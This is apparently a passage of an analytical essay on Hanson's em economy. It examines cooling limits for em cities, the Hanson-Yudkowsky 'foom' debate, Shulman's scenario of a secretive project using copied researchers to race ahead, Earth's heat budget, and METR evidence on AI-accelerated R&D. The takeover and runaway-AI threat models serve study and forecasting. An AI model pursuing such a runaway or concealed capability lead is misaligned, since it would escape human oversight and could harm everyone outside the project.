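A city twice as wide in every direction has eight times the volume to cool but only four times the surface through which coolant can enter. Hanson proposes fractal cooling pipes, which branch from large to small as blood vessels do. He says the share of the city's volume taken up by pipes then grows only with the logarithm of the volume, so each doubling of the volume adds the same amount to that share.

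A simple model shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a city is divided into cubes, each with one supply pipe and one return pipe. These cubes are grouped into cubes twice as wide, with larger pipes, and so on up to the size of the city. If pipes are always twice as wide in cubes twice as wide, each size of pipe fills the same share of the city. If that share is 4 percent, a city 1 kilometre wide with twelve sizes of pipe, serving cubes down to half a metre across, would be 48 percent pipe. Doubling the city's width to 2 kilometres would add one more size of pipe and raise the total to 52 percent.

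A billion kilo-ems at the brain's 20 watts, packed into one cubic kilometre, would give off 20 kilowatts per cubic metre. An AI rack today has more than three times that power density, with about 130 kilowatts in less than 2 cubic metres. In the model, the slurry in the city's main pipes would move at about 2 metres per second. In a city 10 kilometres wide it would move at about 20 metres per second, which pumps could manage, but the city would need some 200 times the flow of the Amazon. The supply of cool water would run out long before the space for pipes, and Hanson makes his claim conditional on large reservoirs of cool air or water. How much heat the whole Earth can shed is a separate limit.

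One reader of the blog post objected that if the pipes' share of the city keeps growing, it must eventually pass 100 percent. Hanson replied that engineers can also raise the pressure to push more coolant through the same pipes, so the cost can keep growing logarithmically. In the model above, the pipes would fill the city only at a width of about 8,000 kilometres, so the objection matters little for a city on Earth unless its hardware gives off far more heat than the model assumes.

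Hanson then argues that the extra output of larger cities can outweigh the space lost to extra pipes. Economists often model a city's output as growing slightly faster than the activity inside it. If output grows as activity to the power of 1.1, expanding a city from 1 to 2 kilometres raises output per cubic metre by about 13 percent, even though pipes take up an additional 4 percent of the volume. This gain depends on people across the city being able to work together, so signal delay may limit it before cooling does.

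Hanson's estimate that pipes fill about half of the city is weaker. In the blog post he derives it from the cost rule, but half the budget does not necessarily buy half the volume, because part of the money goes on generating power and a cubic metre of pipe may cost much less than a cubic metre of computers. If pipe cost a tenth as much, a city that spent equally on pipes and computers would be about 90 percent pipe by volume. The share also changes with the size of the city, under Hanson's logarithmic rule.

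### From the edge of the city to the centre

High rents would cause the centre of an em city to extend high above ground and also below it. In the book's chapter *Infrastructure*, Hanson expects the centre to use the densest hardware even where it costs more per operation, and the upper floors to use lighter hardware that needs less structural support. Devices that are not fully deterministic would also be more common in the centre if they take up less space and need less cooling. Whole districts might have domes to keep out dust and damp, and the heat, pressure or chemicals inside could be toxic to humans. In his chapter summaries, Hanson adds that buildings would consist of modular units joined into a lattice to brace each other against the wind.

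In an earlier blog post, *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson guessed that air would cool the outskirts, water would cool the districts closer in, and molten salt might cool the centre. Common molten salts freeze above 200°C, so hardware in the centre would have to run much hotter than in the version with slurry. At 250°C the Landauer limit is about 1.7 times its value in a warm room, and ordinary silicon leaks a lot of current. Hanson proposed an auction to fit together neighbours with such different needs. Each bidder would state the space, power and cooling it wants, the surface temperature and vibration it can tolerate, and the weight it needs others to support. The auction would then pick the combination of bids with the highest total value.

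## Does room below the physical limits imply a runaway AI?

Brains run far more slowly, and use far more energy per operation, than physics requires. Some AI theorists take this as a reason to expect that one AI system could improve itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world, which they call a "foom". Hanson accepts most of the physics but thinks a foom is unlikely. He debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

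### The headroom claim

Yudkowsky argued that a brain could run a million times faster without being shrunk or cooled, and without reversible computing. At that speed, a year of thought would take about 31 seconds. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, also gives off about a million times as much heat as the Landauer limit requires. Yudkowsky (2008) made the same argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

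He also saw no reason to think the brain's software is closer to its limits than its hardware. Evolution built the human mind through small changes to an ape's, and humans are presumably close to the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky as guessing that one AI could go from weak to dominant "within a few weeks". Yudkowsky answered that a 2-gigahertz processor can carry out 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week.

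The energy part of the claim is too optimistic for ordinary chips. Hardware at the Landauer limit could run a brain a million times faster on the same 20 watts, if one bit operation could replace each synaptic operation. But Sandia's practical limit for fast ordinary logic is 28,000 times the Landauer limit. At that practical limit, the same brain would draw 560 kilowatts in 1.3 litres, about four times the power density of a nuclear reactor core. Engineers would have to spread the hardware out, which lengthens signal delays, or use the reversible circuits that Yudkowsky thought unnecessary.

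Hanson nevertheless estimates a similar speed from signal and switching times, so the two men disagree mainly about what fast minds would do to the world.

### Is the brain already close to the limits?

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argues in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* that there is little room to improve on the brain's energy efficiency, because the brain is already close to the best achievable for the kind of computing it does.

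At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. If a brain has a hundred trillion synapses and each passes about one signal per second, each signal uses some 70 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, known as the Landauer limit. This comparison overstates the waste, because a synaptic signal does more than erase a bit. It combines a graded input with a stored strength, and much of the energy is used to send the signal along a wire. Reliable signals also need far more energy than the Landauer limit.

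*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, objects that he rules out better wires because he regards superconducting connections as impractical for the foreseeable future. The reply points out that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. It adds that impracticality is an engineering constraint, whereas only a thermodynamic limit could show that no future inventor will beat the brain.

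The reply is right about what Cannell's argument can prove, but the argument may still be a fair guide to hardware that engineers can build soon, which matters for a foom that takes weeks. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist who studies the thermodynamics of computation, said that the brain's huge energy use suggests evolution has optimised it heavily, but that researchers know too little about how brains compute even to state the problem precisely. Frank told Open Philanthropy that he saw no evidence of anything like reversible computing in biology. Evolution may have produced brains that use ordinary dissipative signals well without ever producing reversible computing, the method with the most room for improvement.

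Even a perfectly efficient brain would leave room for more capable minds. A computer can draw more than the brain's 20 watts, and people with similar brains differ enormously in what they achieve. A commenter on Cannell's essay cited the mathematician John von Neumann as an example. Energy efficiency determines how much power each added mind needs, so a project's total power supply limits how many minds it can run.

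### From fast minds to economic growth

Hanson starts from the premise that an em's cost is proportional to its speed. A kilo-em does the work of a thousand human-speed ems and costs about as much, so speeding ems up adds no labour for a given amount of hardware. A kilo-em is also no cleverer than the original person and makes the same mistakes, only sooner. Since nobody can usefully redesign an em, running it faster doesn't directly give it a better mind. Hanson's chapter summaries accordingly list the idea that fast minds greatly increase growth among the "growth myths".

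The economy still doubles within weeks because factories can make workers. In a standard textbook model, output depends on machines and labour, with exponents of about one third and two thirds. Doubling only the machines therefore raises output by 26 percent, while doubling both doubles output. An em economy can double both as fast as its factories can copy themselves and the computers that ems run on. Stronger competition and the greater importance of computers add to growth.

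An economy that doubles every month would seem slow to a kilo-em, for whom a month lasts 82 subjective years. Relative to how fast its inhabitants think, this economy grows more slowly than a human economy that doubles every fifteen years. The time needed to make and move physical things limits how fast it grows.

Hanson's last argument is that gains would spread through the economy. His example in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and his team spent years using them that way. The team never came close to dominating anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and a large community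 of builders and users makes the small improvements. He expects ems to be similar, with knowledge leaking between projects, competitors copying the leader, and the whole economy speeding up together.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson treats minds as sealed boxes that resemble humans except in price. He argued that having more minds is different from having faster minds, because ten thousand researchers working for one year can't do the work of a hundred researchers working for a hundred years. He also distinguished both from having bigger or better-designed minds, since a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's but four chimpanzees don't equal one human.

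He offered a simple model of researchers who run on the computers they improve. Let y be the natural logarithm of computer speed, and choose the unit of time so that human researchers raise y by one per unit. If the researchers' own speed rises with that of the computers, then:

- rate of progress: dy/dt = eʸ
- solution: y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant

If human researchers double computer speed every 18 months, the first doubling in Yudkowsky's model takes 13 months, the second takes half as long, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after 26 months. Yudkowsky expected speed to follow this curve only for as long as human researchers could otherwise have kept up exponential progress, so he did not expect it to reach infinity.

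Hanson replied that anyone can get such a result by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. A small change to the model supports him. If a tenth of the work behind each doubling is experiments and factory construction that faster thinking can't speed up, no doubling can take less than 1.8 months. Progress would then be very fast but steady, and not far from Hanson's own forecast.

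The two also disagreed about how much of intelligence comes from a few deep insights. Hanson noted that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply its ability by about a million, but he thought even that was far too little for one project to take over the world. In his own AI research, he had seen many variations on a few old designs, in systems that had too little knowledge. If systems improve mainly by accumulating knowledge, many firms can share and trade it, and one project can hardly get far ahead of the others.

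Yudkowsky's best answer was that Hanson's defense was incomplete, because AIs could together outrun humans even if no single AI outran the others. Hanson expected AIs to spare humans because they would rely on the same laws and property rights to keep peace among themselves. Physics can't settle whether he was right, because his argument is about institutions.

### Shulman's argument that ems could foom too

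Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, argued that a foom could start even with ems. The first project to make an em more cheaply than it can hire an engineer would run copies of its own best engineers. Its research would then depend on computing hardware instead of the supply of experts.

He described this with three quantities: s, the researcher-years already spent on em design; h, the project's hardware; and e, the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate h × e, and e depends on s. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. Progress slows if e rises more slowly than that and accelerates if it rises faster.

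In Shulman's equation, ten times the hardware makes the same history unfold ten times as fast, but cannot turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. This is more limited than the explosion he claimed a large increase in hardware would set off. The effect could still be dramatic. Shulman imagined a government giving its server farms to a project that had employed a few thousand people, so that it could run many millions of ems. With a thousand times as much research labour, the project could in principle do ten years of work in less than four days.

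Such a large number of added researchers would normally be inefficient, since they would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. But Hanson's cost rule weakens his argument here, because the project could run a thousandth as many ems at a thousand times the speed for about the same money. It could not speed up testing on physical hardware.

Hanson answered that a project using its own ems for research bears an opportunity cost, the rent that others would pay for them, so its researchers are not really cheaper than anyone else's. James Miller, another economist, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that this works only after the leader has started to sell. A project that keeps its design secret has researchers that nobody else can rent, and it can earn money anonymously from music, games or software. He also thought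 copies of a few loyal people could form a far more united organisation than any human group. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so loyal, given how twins and ideologues quarrel.

The opportunity cost argument is a good one for an open market in ems, but Shulman's scenario needs only a few months of secrecy. AI companies now do something similar. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's observation that they use unreleased models stronger than any they sell, with far more computing power than their customers have.

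### The Earth's heat budget

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 6,100 times as much. Energy use would have to double 12.6 times to match it. If energy use doubled every month along with the economy, that would take just over a year, about as long as Hanson expects the em era to last. With weekly doublings, it would take three months.

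If a human-speed em used 20 watts, as the brain does, a kilo-em running 1,000 times faster would use 20 kilowatts, and 122,000 terawatts would run 6 trillion of them. Hanson's baseline allows for trillions of ems. A trillion kilo-ems would need 20,000 terawatts, so if the population is at the upper end, his world depends on hardware more efficient than the brain.

Heat would become a problem well before the twelfth doubling. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but nuclear power, or sunlight collected in space, adds heat. The planet must warm to radiate that heat away, and its radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Monthly doublings would bring the extra heat to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight in six months. That would eventually warm the surface by about 0.7°C, and by more once the air held more water vapour. Extra heat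 equal to all the absorbed sunlight would raise the average surface temperature to about 70°C.

The oceans would delay this by absorbing heat. If heat output doubled every month until it reached 122,000 terawatts, the total heat released would warm the oceans by less than 0.1°C, if engineers could spread it evenly through their full depth. Seven more doublings would warm them by about 10°C. In an era this short, how much heat the oceans can store could matter more than how fast the planet loses it.

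Growth could also continue without more energy. Four times as many adiabatic processors can do twice the work on the same power, so if factories doubled the number of processors every month, output would double every two months. Fixed losses and leakage would eventually end this growth.

None of this prevents a foom. A project that starts with a 1-gigawatt data centre could double its power use almost 27 times before it matched the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Hanson's economy and Yudkowsky's single AI both have enormous room to grow, and the speed of either depends on how quickly somebody can build more capacity.

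### Would ems come first?

Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, judging by the field's rate of progress when he wrote. Language models now do paid work, but no one has emulated a human brain, and even the mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku ran far slower than real time.

The research organisation METR measures AI models' progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

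The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is 18 months of progress at METR's doubling time. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

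Judgement remains a weakness of AI models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hanson needed the premise that AI has not come halfway to human ability to ensure a long period in which employers want em labour because nothing else can do the work. AI already does a good part of that work, and no em exists or seems close. In *AI #170*, Mowshowitz quotes Hanson himself describing language models as sitting next to him all the time and doing what he tells them. A defender could still say that AI has not reached the halfway point, because "halfway to human ability" has no agreed scale.

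### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Developers routinely redesign these systems, which now help with the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck ahead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use the estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

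A second sign comes from OpenAI's figures on its models' error in predicting unseen text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to early 2026. A more mundane explanation, from a commenter on the forum LessWrong in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If that is right, the faster improvement comes partly from a backlog and should fade.

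Faster progress does not necessarily mean a foom. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first link has proved much stronger than he expected. The second is uncertain because research also needs computing power for experiments. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power limits progress immediately, but it could do so later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". This argument is close to Hanson's old complaint about models that leave out the other inputs.

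The evidence on whether one project can pull away is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sped up in the same year, as Hanson's picture of shared progress suggests. But Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In Hanson's historical examples, leaks kept leaders from pulling away, and the companies are trying hard to prevent leaks.

### Which physical arguments apply to other AI?

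Landauer's limit, the tradeoff between gate speed and energy, the need for cooling pipes, and the heat budget apply to any computer, whatever program it runs. Faster minds also benefit from smaller bodies, whether or not they are emulations.

Hanson's speed estimates apply less well to language models. He based the millionfold figure on the delays in neurons and nerve fibres, and his claim that speed is cheap on the brain's extreme parallelism. A language model has a different structure and must produce its tokens in order, so engineers would need to work out its top cheap speed separately. His estimate that a typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed is even less relevant, because he derived it from how long a human mind can work before it becomes inflexible, and developers can retrain or replace a language model.

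Signal delay still limits how closely distant machines can work together, but AI systems may not need to talk to each other to share what they learn. Hanson's ems do, because nobody can merge what two of them have learned. Developers can train one model on the work of thousands of copies and distribute the result, and a delay of a tenth of a second hardly affects that process.

Hanson's growth argument still holds for anything that factories have to make, including chips and power plants. But better software can raise the output of existing chips without any new hardware, and Hanson excluded most growth of that kind from the em economy by ruling out redesign of the emulations.
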